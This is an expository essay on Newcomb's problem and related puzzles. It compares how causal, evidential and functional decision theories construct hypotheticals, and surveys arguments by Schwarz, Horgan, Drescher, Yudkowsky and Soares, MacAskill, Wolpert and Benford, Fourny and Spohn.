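Situations in which an agent takes an option can differ in why she takes it. In *Why would you do that?*, Schwarz considers a person who stays away from a cliff edge because she is afraid of heights. If she would have been unafraid had she gone to the edge, going might look better than staying away, as though she could choose not to be afraid. If she would have gone in spite of her fear, through some glitch in her brain, she would presumably have turned round at once and sought medical advice. Neither is the situation she wants to evaluate when she asks whether to go. Schwarz is a committed two-boxer,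 but he says he does not know exactly how to spell out what causal decision theory should say about such cases.

The states can also differ in what the predictor forecasts. Suppose the predictor scanned a two-boxer's brain yesterday with a scanner of limited resolution. In one lawful history, a few particles were in slightly different places all along. The difference was too small for the scanner to detect, but it grew overnight and led her to take one box. The prediction is the same as in our world, so the opaque box is empty and she gets $0. In another lawful history, she grew up with a different temperament that led her to take one box, the scanner detected it, and she gets $1,000,000. The laws determine the payoff in each history, but not which history we mean when we ask what would have happened if she had taken one box.

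The history with the microscopic change resembles ours more closely, which is a good reason to choose it when it is available, but it may not be. If the laws and the predictor's construction guaranteed that every prediction was correct, no lawful history with that predictor could combine one-boxing with an empty box. The two-boxer would then have received $1,000,000 by one-boxing if we keep the laws and the predictor fixed, but still $0 if we allow a small miracle just before her choice.

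## The view that the decision theory supplies the payoffs

A decision theory ranks options by constructing a hypothetical for each one. On the view that the theory supplies the payoffs, its rule for constructing hypotheticals determines each option's payoff. Two people who agree about every line of a world program can therefore disagree about what the payoff of the untaken option would have been, without either of them having missed a fact.

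The two-boxer whose brain the predictor scanned gets $1,000. The laws of physics allow one history in which she one-boxes and gets $0, and another in which she one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. A causal decision theorist compares her $1,000 with the $0, and a functional decision theorist compares it with the $1,000,000. Supporters of this view think the two theorists disagree about how to choose, and that no further measurement of the brain, the scanner or the boxes could settle the disagreement.

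### Which "would" should guide a choice

Terence Horgan argued for one-boxing along these lines in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's Problem* (1981). Lewis's account of counterfactuals relies on the closest worlds, but worlds can resemble ours in many respects, so "closest" is vague. Horgan argued that an agent in Newcomb's problem should resolve the vagueness by giving most weight to the predictor's being right, rather than to a matching past, as a causal theorist does. He called this a backtracking resolution.

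His reason is that the backtracking resolution compares getting $1,000,000 from one box with getting $1,000 from two, and the agent is nearly certain that one of these outcomes will occur. The causal theorist's resolution compares one of them with a payoff of $0 or $1,001,000, which she is nearly certain she will not get.

A causal theorist can accept this and still take both boxes. The agent expects never to get $1,001,000 because she expects that the predictor has foreseen her choice. But if the million is in the box, taking both boxes would get her $1,001,000. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz grants Horgan that when the predictor is highly reliable, a backtracking reading can become available, on which a one-boxer would get the million. But he says the other reading remains available, and is much more natural when the predictor is less reliable. So Schwarz and Horgan agree that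 English allows both readings, but disagree about which to use in choosing.

In *Good and Real*, Drescher (2006) tries to show how genuine choice is compatible with a mechanical universe, and sketches a computational model of reasoning about what would happen if something else occurred. In a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, he describes an agent in a simulated world with fruit on one side and a cliff on the other. The program determines from the start that the agent will move towards the fruit, and the agent does so partly because it works out what would happen if it moved the other way. Lewis and the computer scientist Judea Pearl have both given technical accounts of this "would", but Drescher doubts that either is the right one for making choices.

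Drescher's example is a property that a total state of the universe has if the laws of physics imply that his right hand is raised a billion years later. If he wants the universe to have had this property a billion years ago, he need only raise his hand now. Doing so doesn't change or cause anything in the past, but Drescher holds that he has as much choice about whether the past state had the property as he has about raising his hand. In Newcomb's problem, the million likewise depends on whether an earlier state of the world was one that leads to one-boxing, so he would take one box.

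Elga's "Newcomb on the past" has nearly the same structure, but there the argument for two-boxing implies that the agent should keep her hand down. The physics is the same in both cases. Drescher uses "would" in a sense that holds the laws fixed and lets the ancient state vary, while the causal theorist holds the ancient state fixed. Drescher admits that a fully convincing argument would need a theory of the relation he has in mind, and he doesn't provide one in the talk. Instead, he says what such a theory ought to imply in a few test cases, and a causal theorist would dispute those answers.

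### Three places to change a graph

Pearl's method of intervention gives counterfactuals an exact meaning once someone has drawn a graph and chosen a variable to change. In *Decision theory*, a post on the forum Less Wrong, Salamon notes that someone first has to turn the counterfactual, stated in English, into a list of variables to change.

In Newcomb's problem, everything depends on that step. Salamon describes three variables that could stand for the agent's choice:

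- The action itself. The prediction stays as it was, so taking both boxes looks better by $1,000.
- The agent's innards, meaning the physical circuitry between its senses and its actions. The predictor scanned this circuitry, so changing it also changes the prediction, and one-boxing looks better.
- The output of the mathematical computation that the agent carries out. The predictor's simulation carries out the same computation, so again the prediction changes and one-boxing looks better.

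In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the move that looks better can depend on whether we imagine changing the agent's innards or its computation. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the opponent runs the same algorithm as the agent but cannot scan the agent's brain. Defection looks better if we imagine changing the agent's innards, because that has no physical effect on the opponent, but cooperation looks better if we imagine changing the algorithm's output, because that changes both players' moves.

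The view requires the three kinds of agent to agree about what depends on what and to differ only over where to intervene. In the comments on Salamon's post, one reader says that the agents have different graphs, although they need to differ only in the variable they change. Another suggests combining the graphs, with an arrow from the algorithm to the innards and another from the innards to the action. If everyone accepts this, the requirement is met. But a causal theorist may reject the combined graph on the ground that a piece of mathematics does not cause anything and so has no place in a causal graph.

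### One formula with a gap in it

Yudkowsky and Soares give the view its most exact form. They write the expected utility of an action a as:

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) × U(o)

The formula has the same form as Gibbard and Harper's, with U(o) for the value of an outcome o. The term x is what the agent has observed so far, and P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability that o occurs in the hypothetical where the agent does a after observing x. The meaning of the hooked arrow depends on the theory, which supplies a rule for turning the agent's model of the world, M, into a hypothetical for each action.

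| Theory | What the world-model contains | How to construct the hypothetical for an action |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Probabilities | Condition on the agent's taking the action |
| CDT | Probabilities and a graph of causes | Intervene on the physical action |
| FDT | Probabilities and a graph that also includes logical dependence | Intervene on the output of the decision function |

For an agent who is nearly certain to take both boxes, the probability of "one box ↪ $1,000,000" is 0.99 on EDT and FDT but 0.01 on CDT. She can use either number without changing her opinion about what is in the box or how much she wants money.

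The idea that theories share a formula and differ over how to fill it in comes from the causal decision theorist James Joyce. His 1999 book *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* contains a representation theorem, a proof that anyone whose preferences and conditional beliefs satisfy certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. Evidential and causal theorists can both accept it. On Joyce's account, they disagree about "the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated", roughly the set of beliefs an agent should adopt to judge an action. Joyce still thinks that one perspective is correct, but in his framework neither the theorem nor the theory of value that goes with it determines which one.

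Yudkowsky and Soares go further and treat hypotheticals as tools. They liken them to notes on scratch paper that an agent makes from its beliefs, uses to compare actions and then throws away. A hypothetical is neither a belief nor a possible world that exists independently of the agent, so an agent that imagines one-boxing and finding an empty box is not claiming that any such world exists.

FDT uses subjunctive dependence to work out what would follow from a different choice. When two systems compute the same function, their behaviour subjunctively depends on that function, even if they have never been in contact. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a scribe in Paris who writes down whatever a calculator displays. What she writes depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively, since she would have written something else if it had displayed something else. But if that calculator and one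 in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours don't subjunctively depend on each other. If the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. An FDT agent imagines changes only in what subjunctively depends on its decision function. *Functional Decision Theory* takes the graph of these dependencies as an input, and describes working out such graphs from observation and experiment as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

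### Why preferences do not settle the rule

Soares and Fallenstein argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014) that an intelligent agent could not work out for itself which decision rule best serves its preferences, because "best" already depends on a rule. They call the combination of an agent's preferences and its way of forming counterfactuals its "optimization target".

Suppose a CDT agent is about to be copied, and that the agent and its copy will then play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Before the copying, the agent can rewrite its own code. Any change will carry over to the copy, so becoming a cooperator raises the agent's payoff from 1 to 2, and CDT recommends it. Now suppose that the agent missed that chance, and that each of the two can rewrite itself after the copying.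 If the other cooperates with probability p, the agent expects 2p from cooperating and 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1 from defecting, so CDT recommends leaving the code alone. The agent's optimization target has changed even though its preferences are the same.

A causal theorist can easily explain this case. The advice changes because the causal facts change: rewriting the code before the copying causes both copies to cooperate, while rewriting it afterwards affects only one. Yudkowsky and Soares report that some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept this kind of inconsistency over time as rational.

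Soares and Fallenstein call their harder case retro blackmail. A researcher has a copy of an agent's original source code and a virus that, if released, will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. After the researcher gets the code, but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the agent can rewrite itself so that it never pays. The researcher takes this into account when studying the original code, so an agent that would rewrite itself will not be blackmailed.

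Under CDT, the agent should reject the rewrite. The researcher is studying the old code, and nothing the agent does now can affect that code. If the researcher concludes that the agent will pay, an agent that can no longer pay loses $150 million instead of $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a CDT agent could be willing to pay $49 million to avoid the patch. So a CDT agent that can improve itself freely does not turn into an FDT agent. An agent judges proposed changes by its own theory's hypotheticals, so letting it decide can't show which hypotheticals are right.

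### The predictor that would have erred

If the rule for constructing hypotheticals belongs to the theory, we can criticise the rule. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a CDT agent called Carl, who meets a perfect predictor and walks away with $1,000. Carl says that if he had taken one box, he would have left with nothing, which would mean that the predictor had made a mistake. They regard this as the basic flaw in CDT. Carl knows that the predictor never errs, but he imagines it erring whenever he considers a different action.

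The causal theorist can defend Carl by pointing out that a "perfect" predictor might always be right even though it could have been wrong. *Two-boxing is irrational* explains that, on Gibbard and Harper's reading, either "if I one-boxed, the predictor would have predicted it" or "if I two-boxed, the predictor would have predicted it" is false, even for a predictor that is always right. The false conditional is the one about the option the agent does not take. This is no contradiction, just as a driver who has never crashed can truly say that she would have crashed if she had looked away at the last junction.

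Schwarz puts the defence in terms of an ordinary box. The box is empty, the agent cannot affect what is in it, and the demon who prepared it has been wrong before. If she took only that box, she would get an empty box. This is convincing for a fallible predictor. But if the laws and the predictor's construction rule out mistakes, the defence needs something like Lewis's small miracle.

Carl might also appeal to dominance. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this only restates CDT's rule. Comparing options by dominance requires choosing what to hold fixed. If the agent holds fixed the predictor's accuracy instead of the prediction, switching from one box to two makes her worse off. Each rule for constructing hypotheticals has its own version of dominance, so dominance cannot be a neutral test between them.

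### Death in Damascus

A problem that Gibbard and Harper popularized sharpens the criticism. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him that he will come for him the next day. The man flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there, because their appointment had always been in Aleppo.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death predicts human behaviour perfectly and writes the city in his book in advance. The agent knows that Death will be wherever she goes. Surviving is worth $1,000,000 to her, and fleeing costs $1,000.

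| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

An agent who follows FDT considers only the outcomes in which Death is in the same city as her. Staying is worth $0 and fleeing is worth −$1,000, so she stays and saves the fare.

CDT holds Death's location fixed. If q is the probability that he is in Damascus:

- Stay: $1,000,000(1 − q)
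- Flee: $1,000,000q − $1,000

Suppose she is 90% sure she will stay, and therefore 90% sure Death is in Damascus. Staying is then worth $100,000 and fleeing $899,000, so she decides to flee. But once she expects to flee, she should expect Death in Aleppo. At q = 0.1, staying is worth $900,000 and fleeing $99,000, so she decides to stay. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023), which uses Lewis's version of CDT, classifies the problem as decision instability.

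She could stop revising her beliefs and leave with an opinion she knows is out of date, or keep revising them until Death arrives. Joyce and Frank Arntzenius offer a better solution, in which she settles on probabilities that give her no reason to change her mind. The two options are worth the same when q = 0.5005, so she gives herself a 50.05% chance of staying and a 49.95% chance of fleeing. She might pick a city using a random-looking procedure, but Death can predict the result, so she still dies.

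Now someone offers her, for $1, a coin that is truly random, so that not even Death can predict how it will land. If she lets it choose the city, she has a 50% chance of living. On CDT she should refuse it. With Death's location held fixed, tossing the coin is worth the average of staying and fleeing, less the price:

($1,000,000 − $1,000) ÷ 2 − $1 = $499,499

Whatever q is, the better of the two options is worth at least their average, $499,500, so the coin is always worth at least $1 less. (Yudkowsky and Soares give $500,500 for an agent using Joyce's method, but their payoffs yield $499,500.) The agent therefore turns down an even chance of survival to save a dollar, even though she is certain that she will die without the coin. An FDT agent would buy the coin, because it compares $499,499 with the coin to $0 without it.

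Gibbard and Harper accept the instability. On their view, any reason the man has for thinking that he will go to Aleppo is a reason for thinking that he would live longer in Damascus. Death is in only one of the cities, so if the man meets him in Aleppo, he would have survived by staying in Damascus. Whichever city he chooses will turn out to be the wrong one. A causal theorist can say something similar about the coin. Death wrote down the appointment before anyone offered the coin, and tossing it will not change where he is. One of the cities is already safe, and the coin only picks a city at random.

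This answer is consistent, but it is much harder to accept here than in Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer's hypotheticals imply that she will get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, and the extra $1,000 is there when she does. The agent in Damascus relies on hypotheticals in which one of her two options saves her, although she is certain that neither will. CDT values going without the coin at about half a million dollars more than she expects to get.

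### Hypotheticals that contradict what the agent can see

FDT has hypotheticals that conflict with the agent's beliefs too. Drescher describes a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor puts the million in the large box only if a simulation shows that the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full. Drescher says that an agent who sees the million should still leave the $1,000 behind, because if she took both boxes, the million would not be there, even though she can see that it is. FDT gives the same advice for the same reason.

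MacAskill gives a case with higher stakes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent faces two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it, and the right one is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor left a note saying that the agent would take the right box. Nobody else is alive, and the agent will never meet another predictor.

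FDT recommends the left box because, if the agent's algorithm returned "left", the simulation would have returned "left" too, and there would be no bomb. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory should imply that an agent who knows the exact outcome of each option ought to take the one with the best outcome. FDT violates this principle.

In a similar case about blackmail, Yudkowsky and Soares accept such consequences. An FDT agent takes the action whose hypothetical has the highest expected utility, even if it does badly in its actual situation. With MacAskill's numbers, an agent disposed to take the left box saves $100 in nearly every case and dies once in 10²⁴. This disposition has the higher expected value unless she would give up more than $10²⁶ to avoid burning to death. But the agent in front of the bomb knows that she is in the exceptional case, and FDT evaluates her act using a hypothetical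 in which she is not.

These cases make it difficult for Yudkowsky and Soares to call CDT's hypotheticals defective simply because they depict something the agent knows to be false, since FDT's hypotheticals can do the same. CDT's leave out the predictor's accuracy, while FDT's leave out a bomb the agent can see. Anyone who prefers FDT's has to defend a claim about what matters in choosing, namely that a hypothetical should preserve the link between prediction and choice but may leave out the observed contents of the box.

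### How far the facts constrain an instrument

Yudkowsky and Soares say that an FDT agent's hypotheticals track dependence relations that she believes exist in the real world. But if a hypothetical can be right or wrong about these relations, the world seems to determine its content, rather than the decision theory. FDT and CDT would then disagree about the facts, as two people might disagree about whether a switch controls a light.

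The view can still hold if the facts determine what depends on what, and in which way, while the theory selects which dependence counts. A causal theorist and a functional decision theorist can agree that the choice does not cause the prediction, and also that the predictor's simulation computes the same function as the agent. They disagree about whether a hypothetical should preserve only the causal connection or the logical one as well. On this version, the theory does not invent the payoffs, since anyone who knows the facts and the theory's rule can work them out.

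Schwarz's comments support separating the rule from claims about what would happen. He reviewed the paper on FDT for a journal, and he complains that it keeps switching between asking what would happen if the agent took one box and asking what would happen if FDT recommended taking one box. He thinks the usual answer to the first question, in English, is that the agent would get whatever is already in the box. He advises Yudkowsky and Soares to stop disputing that and to present FDT as a theory that evaluates an act by supposing that FDT recommends it, rather than by supposing that the agent does it.

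The two suppositions differ in cases of blackmail. An FDT agent refuses to pay because, if FDT recommended refusing, the blackmailer would probably have left her alone. In that hypothetical she never receives a demand, so she never refuses one. But it is trivially true that if she refused, she would refuse, so FDT's hypothetical for refusing can't just describe what would happen if she refused.

If FDT's supporters took Schwarz's advice, they could agree with causal theorists about every ordinary counterfactual. They could say that a two-boxer would have found the opaque box empty if she had taken it alone, and that she should have done so anyway. Physical facts could then fix what the untaken option would have paid in the ordinary sense, while the theory supplied a different number for ranking it. Schwarz doubts that this number is relevant. He says that a person who could avoid ruin by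 paying a blackmailer $1 should pay, because she can no longer choose not to be blackmailed. But he concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

### Supposing what is impossible

FDT's rule is incomplete because it lacks an account of counterpossibles, which are suppositions that something impossible is true. MacAskill tries to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Physics relies on mathematics, so he ends up with a world without atoms, electrons or a million dollars in a box. He considers FDT "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note" until someone explains how such suppositions work.

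Schwarz also doubts Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that Joyce's theorem extends to FDT. The theorem assumes that an agent's degrees of belief are probabilities in the standard sense. An agent who supposes that FDT returns a different output must stay certain of elementary arithmetic to count the money. But elementary mathematics entails that FDT returns the output it actually returns. She would have to be certain of the premises and reject what follows from them, so her degrees of belief would not be probabilities in that sense.

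It is also unclear whether an agent who supposes that FDT gives a different answer to one problem can keep its answer to an unrelated problem fixed. If not, FDT might recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another. Schwarz gives the example of a man deciding whether to have children, who knows that having them would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. A defender could reply that FDT changes only the output for one particular set of beliefs, values and observations, which a father and son are unlikely to share in full. But FDT's advice would be no better in the rare cases where they do.

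Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. An FDT agent needs answers only to narrow questions about how a predictor would respond if the agent's algorithm had a different output, not a general theory of impossible suppositions, and people seem able to answer these questions. This is reasonable for a predictor that runs the agent's own code, but it helps less where people disagree about the answer.

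Schwarz also asks why the supposition has to be impossible. The agent could suppose that she is the kind of person who takes one box, which is false of her but true of other people. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, in which an agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They reject it because the predictor studied the function she actually uses. For the prediction to change too, she has to imagine the predictor responding as if her actual function had a different output, so she is again supposing something impossible.

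Their argument does not fully refute Schwarz's suggestion. If being that kind of person includes having had a one-boxer's brain when the predictor scanned it, the prediction changes for ordinary causal reasons, just as it does when Salamon changes the agent's internal workings. The drawback is that the agent would no longer cooperate with a distant opponent that runs the same algorithm. *Cheating Death in Damascus* treats that kind of cooperation as central to FDT, where all instances of a function vary together in the agent's hypotheticals.

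### Which function a physical system computes

FDT also needs facts about which systems compute the same function, and MacAskill doubts that such facts exist. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. If the minus sign means "negative" in the foreign country, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign, so it runs a different algorithm. If the sign means "positive" there, both calculators run the same algorithm and only the notation differs. The devices are physically the same in either case, so whether they run the same algorithm depends on how people read the display. MacAskill thinks the same applies to an agent and a predictor's simulation, so FDT recommends taking one box on one reading and two on another.

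Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir support his premise in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*. They say that the function a system computes is often indeterminate, and they trace one kind of indeterminacy to the different ways of grouping the system's physical states and matching them to abstract ones.

The minus sign example may not show as much as MacAskill wants. On either reading, the foreign calculator's display depends on the sum, so a different sum would change both displays. An FDT agent could use that connection without deciding whether the algorithms are the same. MacAskill expects the same problem to arise for any account of this dependence. Most theories of computation allow a physical process to run many algorithms at once, because there are many ways to match physical states to computational ones. If some part of the American economy happened to match FDT's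 algorithm, an FDT agent would have to imagine the economy changing along with its choice. Excluding such matches requires a principled restriction on which ones count. A defender might treat the choice of match as subjective, like an agent's starting probabilities, but then two FDT agents with the same evidence could disagree about what their theory recommends.

The line between predicting a choice and merely correlating with it is unclear even when the computation is clear. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. She isn't running anyone's algorithm, so FDT seems to recommend taking two boxes. MacAskill reports that Abram Demski, a researcher who works on these theories, suggested accepting this result. MacAskill replies that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor made the forecast. He also imagines a physical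 process that influences people's choices as well as the contents of the box. FDT treats this as a mere correlation. If an observer inspects the process and fills the box accordingly, FDT presumably treats it as a prediction. If the mechanism were gradually changed into a competent observer, a tiny physical change would at some point have to switch FDT's advice from two boxes to one.

### Choosing a rule without already having one

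Chris Leong objects that choosing which kind of counterfactual an agent should use is circular. We choose by asking how well the agent would do with each kind. That is itself a counterfactual question, so its answer depends on which kind of counterfactual we use.

The case against Carl is an example. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast his answer, that one-boxing would have left him with nothing, with what "we know would have happened" if he had one-boxed. They explain in brackets that this means what would have happened if CDT were the sort of theory that predictably takes one box. That supposition changes the theory's output and the prediction together, as FDT's rule requires. Carl's answer was right by CDT's rule. Horgan came to a similar conclusion about his own argument in a later paper, *Newcomb's Problem: A Stalemate* (1985), where he accepted that each side's defence of its preferred reading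 relies on that reading.

This circularity need not make the choice arbitrary. We also use logic to defend rules of logic, and a rule can still fail by its own standard. CDT comes close to failing this way when it recommends that an agent replace CDT before being copied. But passing this test is limited evidence for a theory, because theories that disagree can both pass. In the retro blackmail case, refusing the patch is better under CDT's hypotheticals, and accepting it is better under FDT's.

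## The view that the problem must state the payoffs

Each theory's hypotheticals support that theory, so arguing about hypotheticals may never end the dispute. Some writers conclude that the fault lies in the problem. They consider a decision problem unfinished if it leaves open what would follow from the untaken option. On their view, failing to solve such a problem is no more a flaw in a theory than failing to find a rectangle's area from its length alone is a flaw in geometry.

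### Which column to stay in

This view fits the way decision theorists usually set up a problem. In the framework that Leonard Savage published in 1954, a problem is a table with a row for each act, a column for each state the world might be in, and a consequence in every cell. Savage's example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. If he adds the sixth egg, he gets a six-egg omelette when it is good and loses all the eggs when it is rotten. If he throws it away, he gets a five-egg omelette in either state.

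Suppose he adds the egg and ruins the omelette. We can find out what would have happened if he had thrown it away by staying in the "rotten" column and reading the other row. Game theorists do much the same when they list a payoff for every combination of the players' strategies. The table already gives what a player would have received from another move, provided the opponents' moves stay the same.

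The method works only if the columns are the right things to hold fixed. The table at the start, with a column for each prediction, gives a one-boxer who found the million $1,001,000 for the other option. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, set beside it a table with the same four amounts in different columns:

| | Predictor is correct | Predictor is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
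| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The same one-boxer is now in the "correct" column, where two-boxing pays $1,000. Neither option dominates, so the agent needs a probability for each column. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, as in Schmidtz and Wright's version, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000.

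Savage gave each column a single probability that doesn't depend on what the agent does. The second table meets that requirement, because the predictor is right 90% of the time given either choice. The table of predictions fails it, because a one-box prediction is much more likely given one-boxing. But *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* notes that many versions of causal decision theory assume a privileged set of states outside the agent's causal control. Once the prediction has been made, the agent controls whether it is correct, so a causal theorist rejects the second table. Anyone who completes the problem by drawing a table therefore takes a side in choosing its columns.

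### Two ways to split one distribution

Wolpert and Benford's argument that Newcomb's problem is incomplete, which appeared in the journal *Synthese* in 2013, moves this disagreement from tables to probabilities. An earlier version, Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, writes y for the agent's choice and g for the prediction. The joint distribution P(y, g) gives the probability of each of the four combinations, and there are two ways to split it:

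- P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)
- P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g)

Both equations hold for any joint distribution. The two sides differ over which factors the agent controls and which the predictor controls. Wolpert and Benford call the one-boxer Fearful and the two-boxer Realist.

Fearful uses the first equation. The predictor's skill fixes P(g | y), so with a 99% predictor the forecast matches the choice with probability 0.99 whatever the agent does. The agent controls only P(y). If q is the probability that she takes one box, her expected payoff is:

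$990,000q + $11,000(1 − q) = $11,000 + $979,000q

This is highest when q = 1, so she takes one box.

Realist uses the second equation and adds that the choice is independent of the prediction, so that P(y | g) is the same for both values of g. The predictor controls r, the probability of a one-box prediction, and the agent controls q. Her expected payoff is:

$1,000,000r + $1,000(1 − q)

This is highest when q = 0, whatever r is, so she takes both boxes. The 99% does not appear in the formula. If the predictor sets r at 0.01 and the agent takes both boxes, the prediction is right with probability 0.99. If she takes one box instead, r stays at 0.01, so the prediction is right with probability 0.01. Realist's agent can therefore change how accurate the predictor is.

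Wolpert and Benford prove that the two sets of assumptions are incompatible. Suppose the agent decides by tossing a fair coin. If the predictor is right 99% of the time given either choice, then 99% of the one-box predictions go with one-boxing, but only 1% of the two-box predictions do. The choice therefore depends on the prediction, but Realist requires the two to be independent. In general, if an agent has some chance of taking either option and the predictor is right with probability α given either choice, independence requires α² = (1 − α)², which holds only when α is one half. This result does not apply to an agent who is certain to take one option, but her choice then fixes the probability of each prediction, which Realist left to the predictor.

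The proof works for a predictor that is 51% accurate as well as for a perfect one, so Wolpert and Benford call perfect prediction a red herring. They conclude that Newcomb's question leaves open which game the agent is playing and "therefore is not properly posed". Once someone specifies the game, the question has a single correct answer.

Another version of *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* calls a game "under-played" if the players' strategies leave more than one joint distribution possible, and "over-played" if they leave none. A story that leaves open which set of assumptions holds is under-played, and so incomplete, while one that includes both sets is over-played, and so contradicts itself. Choosing one set of assumptions fixes either problem.

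Neal replies that Realist's version discards the predictor's skill. This points to a larger difficulty, which is that causal theorists do not share Realist's beliefs. *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) explains that they accept that the predictor's success makes the choice evidence about the prediction, but deny that an agent should use the resulting probabilities to calculate expected utility. These positions are consistent, just as someone can use one distribution for reading a barometer and another for tampering with its needle. Wolpert and Benford have shown that the two distributions differ, which causal theorists already believed.

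They also point out that their equations don't include time, so the analysis stays the same if the "prediction" comes after the choice, or if the predictor watches the agent choose. Realist would then have to assume that she can hide her choice completely. They use this variant to show how much the two sets of assumptions differ. But a causal theorist would take one box if the predictor were going to watch, because the choice would then influence the money. In Newcomb's story, the prediction came first, so the choice cannot influence the money. The equations omit this order of events, which decides the matter for a causal theorist.

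### A choice that could have gone otherwise

Ghislain Fourny traces the same split to two meanings of free choice in *Contingent Free Choice*, and states each one formally.

Under independent free choice, everything outside the choice's future light cone would be just as it actually is, whichever option the agent chose. The future light cone is the region of space and time that a signal from the choice could reach without travelling faster than light. The prediction lies outside that region, so a one-boxer who found the million would still have found it if she had taken both boxes, and the prediction would have been wrong.

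Contingent free choice requires only that, for each option, there is some possible world in which the agent takes it, and that world may have a different past. It therefore allows the further assumption that the prediction is correct in every possible world. Under that assumption, the one-boxer would have found the opaque box empty if she had taken both, which is the counterfactual that Horgan wanted an agent to use. The prediction depends on the choice counterfactually but not causally, and Fourny stresses that the choice sends no signal into the past.

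In Fourny's version, the predictor has been right in all one thousand games so far. This record fits both assumptions equally well, because they differ only about choices that nobody made. Fourny regards one-boxing and two-boxing as equally rational, each under its own assumption. A forum post, *Newcomb's problem as an epistemic Rorschach test*, also describes both camps as internally consistent and as disagreeing about what it means to accept the premises.

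One of Fourny's examples raises a problem for the idea that a complete table of payoffs would be enough. Peter, a baker, can give Mary a loaf, and Mary can then pay for it or not. If he keeps the loaf, both get 0. If he hands it over and she pays, both get 1. If she doesn't pay, he gets −1 and she gets 2.

Under independent free choice, Mary would not pay once she had the loaf, so Peter keeps it and both get 0. Now suppose the players predict each other correctly in every possible world. If Mary were to refuse to pay, Peter would have foreseen it and kept the loaf, so she cannot get it for free. Peter therefore hands it over, Mary pays, and both get 1. The game has a payoff for every combination of moves, but its solution still depends on which counterfactuals hold. Someone who wants the problem to state the payoffs must therefore ask for one payoff per option, which is more than Savage's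 table or an ordinary game provides.

### Why a causal graph may not complete the problem

The missing information may be causal. According to the abstract in ICFO's *New publication in Synthese*, from a research centre in Warsaw, Newcomb's original wording lacks causal information, and the apparent dilemma disappears once someone adds it. But people who agree to describe a scenario causally can still draw different causal graphs of it.

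Soares and Fallenstein object that a detailed graph has no single node for the action, and their objection applies here. Someone has to decide which parts count as the action, which is harder if the agent runs on several machines at once. They grant that treating the action as a single node may be a good shortcut in practice, but doubt that it always identifies the best action. Their example is an agent that might overheat and whose actions take different amounts of computation.

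Suppose that a computer needs a long calculation to decide on one box and a short one to decide on both. If a modeller sets a single action node to "one box", the short calculation stays in place and the machine stays cool. If a modeller instead changes the transistors so that they carry out the long calculation, the machine overheats. Both have intervened on a causal model of the same computer, but the payoffs for one-boxing differ. The objection shows that "use the causal structure" is an incomplete instruction until someone says which part of the structure is the choice. It does not show that causal graphs are useless here, and Soares and Fallenstein think it plausible that some graph could represent such cases.

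Spohn's argument is more surprising, because it uses causal decision theory to conclude that the agent should take one box. He had been a two-boxer since 1976. In the usual causal graph of Newcomb's problem, arrows run to the money from both the choice and the prediction, but no arrow runs into the choice. Spohn traces the missing arrow to a principle he himself had defended, that an agent's beliefs about what she will do play no part in deciding what to do. If the model contains no probabilities for her acts, it cannot represent their causes either.

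But agents can think about the causes of their own acts as well as other people's. Spohn therefore adds a node for the decision, meaning the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. He calls the result a reflexive model. Mechanised causal graphs similarly add a variable for the rule behind each choice.

Spohn develops the idea with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers a person $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks whether she has the intention, and she keeps the money whether or not she drinks. If she decides only at noon, the scan is over and she has no reason to drink. If she decides before midnight, her decision causes both the scanner's reading and, later, the drinking. Deciding to drink is then worth $10,000 less a few hours of sickness. He says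 she should decide to drink and then do so at noon without reopening the question.

In his model of Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision likewise causes both the choice and the prediction. Every arrow runs forward in time. Deciding to take one box causes the predictor to expect it, so a causal theorist should decide to take one box. Removing the decision node from the graph leaves a "shadow arrow" from the choice to the prediction, which looks like backward causation but only reflects their common cause.

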